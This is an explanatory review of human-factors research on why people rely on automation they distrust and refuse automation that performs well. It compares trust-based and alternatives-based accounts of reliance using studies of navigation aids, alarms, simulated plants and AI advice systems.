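# Why people rely on automation they distrust and refuse automation that works

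## Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Automation is any machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person could do or once did. Examples include autopilots, alarms, car navigation and AI systems that give advice. People sometimes follow systems that perform badly and turn down systems that perform better than they do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have explained both mistakes largely by people's tendency to use what they trust and refuse what they do not. Some behaviour does not fit that explanation well.

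Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar city has a navigation app that has already sent her down two wrong streets. She thinks the app is poor, but she follows its next instruction because she has no map, nobody in the car knows the way, and her appointment is in ten minutes.

The driver is invented, but research on driving has examined similar cases. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust in people and in machines, describes a study of a vehicle navigation aid that made errors. Trust and reliance fell less among drivers in an unfamiliar city, who had little confidence in their own route-finding, than among drivers in a familiar one. Because trust and reliance fell together, the study does not show reliance without trust. An experiment with automated hazard signs, also cited in the review, comes closer. Drivers who trusted neither the signs nor themselves were in a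 double bind, and their workload rose.

The opposite case comes from a laboratory. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. About half the pictures contained one. After each judgement the student saw the output of a program that scanned the picture for contrasts suggesting a human being. At the end the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the program had made. Every student then chose whether to be rewarded for the program's answers or their own, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen pictures. Of the students told that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment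 by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students did the same after hearing that the program had made half as many errors as they had. By rejecting the more accurate program, these students probably earned less.

Describing the two cases requires four terms. Trustworthiness is how well a system does what the person needs, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Trust is the person's attitude towards the system. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output. Trust propensity is a person's general readiness to trust, before they know anything about the particular system.

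Each of the four can change while the other three stay the same. If the app's maker corrects the map overnight and the driver doesn't hear of it, the app becomes more trustworthy, but her low opinion of it, her habit of following it and her general disposition towards machines stay the same. If she instead reads a damning review, her trust falls further, but she still follows the app because she has nothing else. If a friend who knows the city then gets into the car, she may stop following the app at once, although neither the app nor her opinion of it has changed. Two students in the soldier experiment could differ in trust propensity, one being wary of machines in general and the other not. After 200 pictures and a count of errors, both may hold the same view of this program, and both may still choose their own answers.

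### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Lee and See collected definitions of trust and found that writers disagreed about what it is. Some defined it as an expectation, for instance that another person will keep a promise. In 1995 the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See call the most widely used definition. A few writers equated trust with the risky behaviour itself.

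Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The question of trust arises only when someone depends on the agent for a goal of their own.

To place this attitude among its neighbours they borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The driver's case runs through it like this:

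1. Belief: the app has been wrong twice, so it is probably unreliable in this part of town.
2. Attitude: she does not trust it.
3. Intention: she will follow it anyway, since she has no other way to find the address.
4. Behaviour: she turns left when the app tells her to.

Other factors come between these steps, so Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. In their account, workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk and self-confidence (confidence in doing the task well without the system) affect whether an attitude becomes an intention. Practical obstacles can then stop people from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to set it up.

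Defining trust as behaviour would erase these differences. A driver who follows an app would then trust it by definition, whether or not she has confidence in it. Lee and See object more generally that researchers who treat trust as an intention or a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload and self-confidence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that researchers still speak of "demonstrated trust" when they measure what people do. Raees and Papangelis argue for treating reliance as a separate construct, partly because a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

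Philosophers have distinguished trust from reliance differently. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tide in this sense. Acting on a supposition does not require believing it, so the driver can rely on the app while doubting that it will get her there. Ferrario also lists what a person could use instead of an AI system, including their own judgement, colleagues, the media and other technologies. He observes that experimenters usually consider only the person's own judgement, because it gives them a measurable baseline. That comparison suits the student's case much better than the driver's, because nothing on the list would help the driver.

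Ferrario, unlike Lee and See, treats trust as a property of reliance itself. Trust is high when a person relies on a system efficiently, either with little monitoring or with strong confidence in its reliability, and anyone who relies on a system trusts it at least a little. This would include a driver who follows a navigation app but checks every instruction against the street signs. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, so a researcher could not be certain from the driver's behavior whether she trusts the app and would have to ask her. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a study can find, because a measure that builds trust into reliance cannot detect people who rely on a system without trusting it.

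### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) provides the terms for how reliance on automation goes wrong. It defines use as human operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving operators with whatever work the machine does not do. This can in turn promote misuse and disuse by operators.

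The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. According to Lee and See, the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Abuse is harder to illustrate with a single event, but a plant operator whom the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed in the 1980s gives some idea of it. He used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and other men also went by smell. Computerised control removed him from these cues and left him uncomfortable. He describes a job that changed to fit the machine, though Lee and See quote him on the cues that support trust and do not call his case abuse.

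Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which they attribute to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times for no fault. The alarm is accurate by the usual measures, yet about ten in eleven of its warnings are false. A less sensitive alarm would give fewer false alarms but miss more faults, so a designer needs to know how common the fault is to balance the two errors sensibly. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Riley described many real incidents in which people ignored automated warnings, with disastrous results.

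Parasuraman and Riley list trust, mental workload and risk among the factors that can influence whether people use automation. Workload mattered in monitoring experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants who also had to perform two other tasks by hand relied too heavily on an automated system and missed its failures, while participants with no other tasks did not. The researchers found the same pattern in highly experienced pilots, so inexperience does not explain it. The evidence on risk is thinner. Dzindolet and colleagues expected high stakes to push people towards doing the work themselves, and they mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers reported turning off their automated systems. Such interviews cannot separate the effect of danger from the effect of bad equipment.

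Parasuraman and Riley warn that automation use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and people differ widely. In the early 1990s, the researchers Lee and Moray had participants operate a simulated pasteurisation plant, running each of three subsystems by hand or automatically. Some participants leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and they rarely switched within a session, even after a fault. Small initial differences may also widen over time, since people who do not use a system have little chance to learn that it works.

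Parasuraman and Riley define use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. By this definition, an operator whose employer requires the automatic mode does not strictly "use" the automation, however much depends on it. The driver is in between. Nobody forces her to follow the app, but she has little decisional freedom, which is the extent to which she can choose whether and how to use the system. Parasuraman and Riley's terms assume a free choice, so they describe the student's case better than hers.

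Calling reliance excessive or insufficient also requires a standard. Dzindolet and colleagues use what a rational decision maker would do. By that standard, a person misuses an aid by relying on it when ignoring it would bring larger gains or smaller losses, and disuses it by ignoring it when relying on it would bring the better result. Lee and See define misuse more narrowly, as failures in which people inadvertently violate critical assumptions about the automation. The driver knows what the app is like, so she violates nothing inadvertently, and whether reliance forced on her in this way counts as misuse is open to dispute.

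The reasons behind a bad choice vary too. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* names three: operators may not realise they have both an automated and a manual option, they may misjudge what each is worth, or they may knowingly pick the one with the lower expected outcome. The students knew about both options, and the error counts made them less likely to misjudge their worth. This suggests that many knowingly chose the worse option, unless they disbelieved the counts. Participants' written justifications, from experiments in the same series, varied. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of participants said they trusted the program less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to earn a reward by their own performance, a reason unrelated to the program's quality.

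The same kinds of people can both misuse and disuse the same kind of machine. In another version of the soldier experiment, participants saw the program's output before they gave their own answer. They erred on 27% of the pictures that the program got wrong and on 13% of those it got right. The pattern was the same whether the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that misuse had become the larger problem, but they call the evidence indirect because it comes from comparing two studies. The studies also used different measures, as one counted errors picture by picture and the other recorded a single choice at the end.

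### Calibration, overtrust and distrust

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Overtrust, above the diagonal, is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it may lead to misuse. Distrust, below the diagonal, is trust that falls short of that capability, and it may lead to disuse.

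Distrust in Lee and See's sense is always a mistake, because it means trusting a system less than its abilities warrant. A person who thinks little of a bad system distrusts it in the ordinary sense but not in theirs. The driver's trust may be perfectly calibrated. If she rates a poor app as poor and follows it anyway, better information about the app would not change what she does.

How well trust matches capability also depends on its resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a navigation app's map but not its traffic estimates. If her trust had high temporal specificity, she would adjust it as the signal came and went.

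Studies of AI advice often judge reliance one piece of advice at a time. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a program that is right 95% of the time will do well overall but still over-rely on the remaining 5%. The table below is coarser because it deals with judgements about whole systems. In it, "good" means good enough for the task by some fixed standard.

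| | The person relies on it | The person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is good** | Appropriate use | Disuse: the student who rejects the better program |
| **The system is poor** | Misuse, on the usual classification: the driver who follows the bad app | Appropriate refusal |

The table does not include trust, so either person could trust the automation more or less and still be in the same cell. The rows also depend on what "good" means. If it meant better than the person's other options, as it does for Dzindolet and colleagues, the driver's app might move up a row without improving.

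### Reliance and compliance

In research on alarms, reliance can have a narrower meaning, which Lee and See take from Joachim Meyer's contrast between reliance and compliance. A hotel guest complies with a smoke detector by leaving the building when it goes off, and relies on it by sleeping while it is silent. Meyer found people more cautious with systems that call for compliance. Frequent false alarms give people reason to stop complying, while missed fires give them reason to stop relying on the detector's silence. Outside alarm studies, "reliance" usually covers both behaviours, as it does from here on.

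### Three accounts of what decides reliance

One account is that people rely on a system to the extent that they judge it trustworthy. Another is that people rely on a system when their alternatives are worse or missing, whatever they think of it. A third is that reliance depends mainly on trust propensity, so people who are slow to trust machines in general hesitate to use even a system that works.

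## The view that people rely on a system as far as they trust it

Most research on automation has explained people's reliance on a system by their trust in it. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) write that drivers decide when to use the automation and when to drive themselves based on how much they trust it. On this view, a system's properties affect whether people use it by changing how much they trust it. If this is right, designers who want people to use a good system and refuse a bad one should concentrate on what people think of the system.

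In the strong form of this view, a person's trust in a system predicts fairly well how far they will rely on it. In the weak form, more trust leads to more reliance if everything else stays the same, but other things may matter more. Researchers who use reliance as a measure of trust need the strong form to be true.

Lee and See argue that trust helps people cope with systems that are too complex to understand fully. A pilot who checked every step of an autopilot's work would gain little from having one. Trust replaces supervision that people have no time for, and it guides them in situations that written procedures do not cover. In one of Lee and See's examples, a crew trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew could have flown by hand, so a lack of alternatives does not explain their reliance. Lee and See expect trust to matter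 less in stable workplaces where rules settle what to do.

### Trust and manual control in a simulated milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996) reported the best-known evidence in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. In two experiments, participants supervised a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant and could either leave part of it to an automatic controller or run that part by hand. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the task for a replication in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, and the rebuilt version shows clearly what the operators did.

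Raw milk collects in a vat. A pump sends it to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run dry, because that shuts the plant down. Operators always adjust the heating themselves, but they can either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch to automatic mode, in which the controller matches the pump's flow rate to that of the milk coming in.

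Following Muir and Moray, Jieun Lee introduced faults in how the pump worked and in what its display showed. The pump delivered exactly the requested flow, always delivered 10% more, or varied at random around the request. The display was accurate, always read 10% too high, or varied at random. Combining these settings gave nine plants, only one of them without faults. The operators had trained for at least eight sessions, and they knew only that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants. After every run, they marked their answers to questions on 100-millimetre lines that ran from nothing at all to extremely high. The questions included how much they trusted the pump, whether it did its job properly, and whether they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment.

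Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's overall performance, so trust depended on the operators' impression of the equipment and not just on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. As the trust view predicts, operators used the automation they trusted and preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored automation more closely when they trusted it less.

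Muir and Moray report a high positive correlation between trust and use. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gathered such figures from many papers. It lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's work, one of .71, from their second experiment, and one of −.16. Each comes from six people. With so few, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .97 (95% interval). The experiments are therefore better evidence that faults lower trust than that use closely follows trust.

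Lee and Moray published an experiment with a similar plant in 1992. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and then partly recovered, even though the fault continued. Perhaps operators learned to work around the fault once they knew what it did. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from this experiment, −.23, −.18 and −.17, all from the same 18 people. None differs clearly from zero in so small a sample, but they don't support the idea that operators who trusted the automation more also used it more.

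In Jieun Lee's replication, faults changed trust a little and use hardly at all. Average trust ranged from about 73 to 85 out of 100 across the nine plants. Operators spent an average of 60% to 68% of their time in automatic mode, and the share was highest in a plant whose pump always delivered 10% too much. The standard deviation between operators was 43 to 48 percentage points in every plant, which is close to the largest possible value and implies that most operators kept to one mode nearly all the time. Only nine of the twelve participants contributed data, because three had let the vat run dry.

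A defender of the trust view could plausibly reply that these faults were mild. If operators abandon automation only when their trust falls below some level, and trust never fell that far, we would expect their time in automatic mode to hold steady, as it did at 64%. But this would also mean that, within the ordinary range of opinion about a system that mostly works, a designer could learn little about use from a trust rating.

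In another attempt at replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce Muir and Moray's finding that trust begins in faith, meaning an expectation about the machine that goes beyond the evidence so far. That result concerns what trust consists of, so it does not bear on whether trust guides use.

### What happens when reliability changes

Experiments that change a system's reliability provide stronger evidence for the view, because the experimenter controls the cause. Patton found six articles that did this and reported both trust and reliance. Both consistently rose when the system became more reliable and fell when it became less so. In one of these experiments, Bowden and colleagues changed only how reliable the system seemed to participants, and trust and reliance still moved in the same direction. This result especially supports the view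 because the system itself performed no better.

Reliability might still raise trust and reliance separately. People could notice that following the system gets good results and follow it more from habit, while their opinion of it also improves. Mediation analysis addresses this by estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Patton reports that Chancey and colleagues (2015, 2017) and Hussein and colleagues (2020) found that trust mediates the effect of reliability on reliance.

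For example, suppose that making a system more reliable raises trust by 20 points and reliance by 15 percentage points, and that among people using equally reliable systems, each extra point of trust goes with half a percentage point more reliance. Then the increase in trust accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points (20 × 0.5), and the greater reliability produces the other 5 in some other way.

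Only the first link in this chain, from reliability to trust, is experimental. Researchers can assign people to a more or less reliable system but not to a level of trust, so the link from trust to reliance remains a correlation, and anything that raises both will inflate it. For example, a person who doubts her own ability may both trust the system more and rely on it more. Even a weak link between trust and reliance can produce clear mediation if reliability changes trust a lot. Patton therefore draws no strong conclusion about trust and reliance from these studies.

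Some evidence suggests that a system's reliability affects people's trust more than their behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a published review of the same question as Patton's dissertation chapter, found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. The exact ratio depends on how ratings and behaviour are put on a common scale, but the finding suggests that improving a system may raise people's trust in it well before they rely on it more.

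### Trust and the use of AI advice

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports the highest correlations in recent work on AI. Sixty laypeople answered school science questions, and twenty medical doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The AI was correct 71% of the time, but half of the laypeople used a version that overstated its confidence and was correct 64% of the time.

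Srinivasan and Thomason then looked only at problems on which the participant's first answer differed from the program's. When the two answers already match, keeping the same answer doesn't show whether the person relies on the program. The researchers compared the trust rating from the end of one problem with what the person did on the next. People switched to the program's answer more often when their trust was higher, with correlations between .796 and .949 in the three groups.

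Doctors accepted 26% of the program's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. High trust therefore went with over-reliance and low trust with under-reliance, among professionals working in their own field as well as among laypeople.

However, these correlations are not comparable with those from the milk plant. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of all participants in a group and calculated the share of switches at each trust rating. The correlation measures how consistently that share rises with the rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so the correlation can be close to 1 even when trust predicts individual decisions poorly.

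The trend in Srinivasan and Thomason's data is real, but the size of their correlations is a poor guide to how predictable a particular doctor is. Suppose people at trust level 0 switch 20% of the time, and that this share rises by 5 percentage points with each level to reach 70% at level 10. The eleven shares lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if each level accounts for the same number of decisions, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about .32, and trust accounts for about 10% of the variation in those decisions.

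Pooling also mixes comparisons between doctors with comparisons of the same doctor at different times. A generally trusting doctor may switch more often than a sceptical one, and the same doctor may switch more often after the program has done well. Either would produce the trend. In addition, the question was about trust in the AI to *help*, which may already include a comparison with the person's own skill. A doctor confident in her own diagnosis could think the program accurate and still expect little help from it.

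In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers evaluated eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checking system. For each claim, the system gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents on which the verdict rested. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Participants who reported more trust tended to have used its verdicts more often, with a correlation of .425. The square of that correlation, about 18%, is the share of the variation in use that a straight-line relation with trust accounts for.

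This relation is moderate by the standards of behavioural research, and the sample was much larger than those in the plant experiments. About 82% of the variation is due to other causes and chance. Participants used 73% of the correct predictions but only 36% of the incorrect ones. Having the documents at hand probably helped them tell the two apart, so a person who trusted the system in general could still reject a particular prediction.

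Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so it is unclear whether trust led to reliance or reliance led to trust. People who had followed the system several times may have reported trust that matched their behaviour. Patton notes that the engineer Sheridan suggested something similar in 1989, that people want to trust what they depend on, so depending on a machine can raise their trust in it. The questionnaire also asked about intentions, not only beliefs, which would strengthen the relation between its scores and behaviour.

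Warren and colleagues report an overall correlation of .425 between trust and agreement. But when they split participants into three groups by the kind of explanation the system gave, the correlation was negative in every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups' averages differ a good deal, and these groups used the predictions at similar rates, with no detectable difference in trust. At least one set of figures is therefore probably wrong or mislabelled. The group correlations average about −.29, the same as the correlation they report between trust and use of the documents. The group figures may belong to that measure, but the paper gives no explanation. The overall correlation deserves some caution until someone resolves this.

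Trust and reliance are much more closely related when studies ask people what they *would* do. For *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha asked 285 American adults to judge written financial advice in styles typical of an AI assistant, a professional planner or an online community. Trust was the rating most strongly associated with intended reliance. After allowing for the other ratings, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust went with a .594-standard-deviation increase in intended reliance. Together, the ratings and background factors accounted for 83% of the variation in intended reliance.

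That percentage is high partly because the two questions are similar. The trust question asked whether participants would trust the advice in the situation described, and the reliance question asked whether they would feel comfortable following it. Participants had no money at stake and never had to follow or ignore the advice. The study shows that people who say they trust a piece of advice also say they would follow it, but they might behave differently.

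### The average correlation across studies

To find out how strongly trust and reliance are related in general, Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's annual conference. Patton included only papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by what people did, such as turning the automation on or agreeing with its output. Patton excluded papers that reported only how accurate people were, because accuracy does not show whether someone followed the system. The search produced 25 correlations from ten papers, with monitoring counted separately.

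The correlations between trust and reliance ranged from −.23 to .71, and Patton gives their average as .15. (The chapter's discussion gives .13, but the 25 listed values average .145.) At an average of .15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton and Wickens also call the average correlation across people "quite low" and conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

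A correlation of .15 is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people in the more trusting half will rely on the system more than the typical person does, compared with 45 of every 100 in the less trusting half. With Warren and colleagues' correlation of .425, the numbers would be about 64 and 36.

This is a serious problem for the strong form of the trust view. It also counts against the common assumption that a company can get people to use a system the right amount by getting them to trust it the right amount. But defenders of the view have several replies, some better than others.

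The plant experiments, which supply five of the 25 correlations, used samples that were too small. Small samples make a result noisy but do not in themselves lower the average. A more promising objection is that Patton counts some groups of people several times. A paper by Chien and colleagues contributes five correlations, and one by Huegli and colleagues contributes six from two samples. Each further correlation from the same people adds less information than one from new people would. The table shows the average under different ways of handling Patton's list.

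| How the correlations are averaged | Average r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| All 25, counted equally | .15 | 2% |
| All 25, weighted by number of participants | .17 | 3% |
| Without samples of fewer than 20 people | .18 | 3% |
| One average per paper, then across the ten papers | .23 | 5% |

Counting each paper once raises the average noticeably, so the complaint is partly justified. Even then, trust explains only about 5% of the variation. However, Patton points out that one paper, by Wiczorek and Meyer, reported a significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant correlation with compliance. If other authors did the same, the true average is lower than the published figures suggest.

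Defenders of this view could also point to measurement error, which probably hides part of the relation between trust and reliance but is unlikely to hide a strong one. Errors in either trust ratings or records of behaviour weaken the correlation between them. Under the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. If both measures had a reliability of .7, a true correlation of .3 would appear as .21. For a true correlation of .5 to appear as .15, both would need a reliability of about .3, which would make them nearly useless.

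### Differences between people and changes within a person

A better defence starts from the fact that nearly all the correlations compare different people who use the same system, while the trust view is mainly about what happens when one person's trust changes. Trust and reliance can be related in one of these cases and unrelated in the other.

Suppose that before a fault, one operator, Anna, rates her trust in the automation at 80 and uses it half the time, while another, Ben, rates his at 50 and uses it 80% of the time. After the fault, both ratings drop by 20 points, and both operators use the automation 20 percentage points less. Each operator relies on it less as their trust falls, as the trust view predicts. But Anna trusts the automation more than Ben and uses it less both before and after the fault, so a researcher comparing the two would find a negative correlation between trust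 and use. This can happen because people use rating scales differently or because they differ in how well they could do the job by hand.

Comparing users of a single system also removes most of the variation in performance, which on the trust view is the main reason people trust one system more than another. The differences in trust that remain come mostly from temperament and from luck with the particular trials. This is like testing whether rain makes people carry umbrellas by comparing people on the same street at the same hour. The low average is therefore compatible with trust having a large effect when systems differ widely in quality.

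The experiments on reliability partly support this defence. Trust and reliance both rise when the system improves, but trust rises faster. The plant studies support it less. They followed the same operators through a series of faults, so they were well suited to detecting changes within a person, but in Jieun Lee's replication operators' choice of mode barely responded to the modest changes in trust. Each operator may have a personal level of trust below which he or she takes over. Lee and Moray proposed in a 1994 paper that self-confidence sets this level, and Patton's own experiments later suggested the same.

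Researchers could settle much of this by recording trust repeatedly and analysing each person separately. Srinivasan and Thomason collected suitable data, with 29 usable trust ratings per person, each given before a decision, but their main analysis pooled everyone. They pooled the data because some people had very few cases at a given level of trust, so those people's averages would vary wildly.

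### Whether the trust question matches the decision

Many questionnaires ask about trust in a system as a whole, while the behaviour being studied concerns one function. Someone may trust a baggage scanner to find knives but doubt its warnings about liquids, and a single rating cannot predict both responses. Kohn and colleagues, whom Patton cites, counted more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, so studies also differ in what they mean by trust.

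Patton's list contains some support for this complaint. Davenport and Bustamante, and Huegli and colleagues in two samples, compared trust with compliance (acting on an alarm) and with reliance in the narrow sense (accepting the system's silence). All four correlations with compliance were negative, averaging about −.11, and all four with reliance were positive, averaging .16. Combining them brings the average close to zero and hides this small but consistent difference. The pattern may be specific to the tasks in these studies, because other papers on the list found clearly positive correlations with compliance, up to .45.

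The remedy would be to ask people about their trust in the specific thing they are about to decide on. Srinivasan and Thomason came closer to this than most, because their participants rated their trust immediately before the next problem. Kapadia and colleagues went further and asked about trust in a specific piece of advice. The relation between trust and reliance appears stronger in such studies. But the more closely the trust question matches the decision, the more it resembles asking people what they are going to do. Such a rating could predict reliance very well without explaining it, because it may already reflect the person's alternatives, the time available and what is at stake. The driver who follows a poor navigation app might say that she would trust its next instruction in her present situation, but also that she doesn't trust the app.

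For this reason, the studies with a general trust rating are the fairer test of the view, despite their noise. They show that trust has some effect on reliance but not that it is the main influence, and in several of them it had no detectable effect.

### Measuring trust by behaviour

Some researchers infer trust from what people do instead of using questionnaires. Patton lists several papers since 2009 that treat reliance as a measure of trust, although most researchers in the field accept that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Behaviour is the more practical measure because it can be recorded continuously. A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show how trust rose and fell during it, and stopping to ask questions interrupts the task.

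Raees and Papangelis add that ratings can mislead because people may misjudge the system they are rating. This makes ratings a poor guide to whether the system is trustworthy, but they can still measure trust, because a person who misjudges a system still has the trust she reports. Raees and Papangelis also note that behavioural measures can mislead because someone may agree with an AI system simply because they had reached the same answer. Counting agreement as trust would then include people who were not following the system's advice.

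The low correlations make it hard to defend using reliance as a measure of trust. If the two share between 2% and 5% of their variation, as Patton's list suggests, knowing who relied on a system tells us very little about who trusted it. Patton's one exception is that when an experimenter changes a system's reliability and reliance rises, it is reasonable to assume that trust has risen too. The size of the rise in trust remains unknown unless someone measures it.

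Patton suggests that monitoring is a better behavioural sign of trust than reliance. People who trust a system less tend to look at it more. The average correlation between trust and monitoring was −.31, so either one accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. The evidence is thin, because this figure averages three correlations from two papers, one with 35 participants and the other with six. Patton left out a paper by Pak and colleagues, in which participants could click to see more information before accepting the system's suggestion. In that study, people who trusted the system more looked more often, with a correlation of .35. Including it weakens the average correlation to −.14.

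Patton's reason for the exclusion is that clicking, reading and weighing new information takes effort, while a glance takes almost none. The distinction is fair, but effort alone cannot explain the reversal, because Warren and colleagues' participants also had to click and read, and those with less trust in the system reported using the documents more. Monitoring also depends on how busy people are. Karpinsky and colleagues found that operators looked at the automated task less as their workload increased, even though their trust in the automation had fallen, so fewer glances do not always indicate more trust.

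Srinivasan and Thomason tested the idea more directly by trying several methods, including trained models, to estimate a person's trust from features of their interactions with the AI. None could accurately identify when trust was low or high, and their main experiments depended on asking people about their trust after every problem.

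## The view that people rely on a system when they have nothing better

Cases like the driver who follows a navigation app she thinks is poor may help explain why Patton and Wickens found a low average correlation between trust and reliance. On another view of reliance, people choose among several ways of meeting a need, so whether they use a system depends less on their opinion of it alone than on how they think it compares with their other options.

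Trust still matters in this view, because people need some idea of how well a system works before they can compare it with anything. But people with the same opinion of a system can rely on it in one situation and refuse it in another.

### The decision rule

According to this view, a person relies on a system when its expected value, less the cost of using it, exceeds that of the best alternative. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *p* be the probability that the person gives to the system being right, *G* the gain from a right answer, *L* the loss from a wrong one, and *c* the cost of using the system in money, time or effort. The value of relying on it is then

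*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

The same sum gives the value of doing the task oneself, asking someone or using another system. Leaving the task undone is worth 0 if that has no bad consequences.

Suppose two people both believe that a free system is right 60% of the time. If a right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing, using the system is worth 60 on average to each of them. The one who expects to be right 75% of the time alone will refuse it, while the one who expects to be right 40% of the time alone will rely on it.

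Suppose the weaker of the two could also ask a specialist who is right 95% of the time and charges 50. The specialist is worth 95 − 50 = 45, less than the system, so this person relies on the system despite knowing of a much more accurate source. The table shows the value of each option, first with no penalty for a wrong answer and then with a penalty of 100.

| Option | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 100 |
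|---|---|---|
| System, right 60% of the time | 60 | 20 |
| System, right 45% of the time | 45 | −10 |
| Oneself, right 75% of the time | 75 | 50 |
| Oneself, right 40% of the time | 40 | −20 |
| Specialist, right 95% of the time, fee 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Leaving the task undone | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the 60% system is worth 20, so a person with no other help does better relying on it than doing nothing. If the system were right only 45% of the time, it would be worth −10, and the person should leave the task undone. The break-even point is 50% because the gain and the loss are equal.

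The penalty also makes the specialist the best choice for the weaker person. A more accurate source is worth paying for when its advantage in accuracy multiplied by *G* + *L* exceeds its extra cost. The specialist's advantage of 35 percentage points is worth 35 without the penalty, which is less than the fee of 50, and 70 with it. A person who still relies on the system at the higher stakes must be unable to pay the fee or to get an appointment in time.

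"No alternative" therefore usually means no acceptable alternative. The driver could park and ask for directions, pay for a taxi or miss her appointment. She follows the app because she thinks each of these would be worse than a probable wrong turn.

The rule also predicts that reliance changes in steps. If people expect to be right 75% of the time by themselves, raising a system's accuracy from 50% to 70% should not lead them to use it, but raising it to 80% should. Dzindolet and colleagues likewise expect a more reliable aid to attract more use only once people think it is better than manual work. They call the result of this comparison the aid's "perceived utility". Such stepwise change could explain why operators of the simulated milk plant hardly changed their use of automation when their trust rose or fell slightly, although habit could too.

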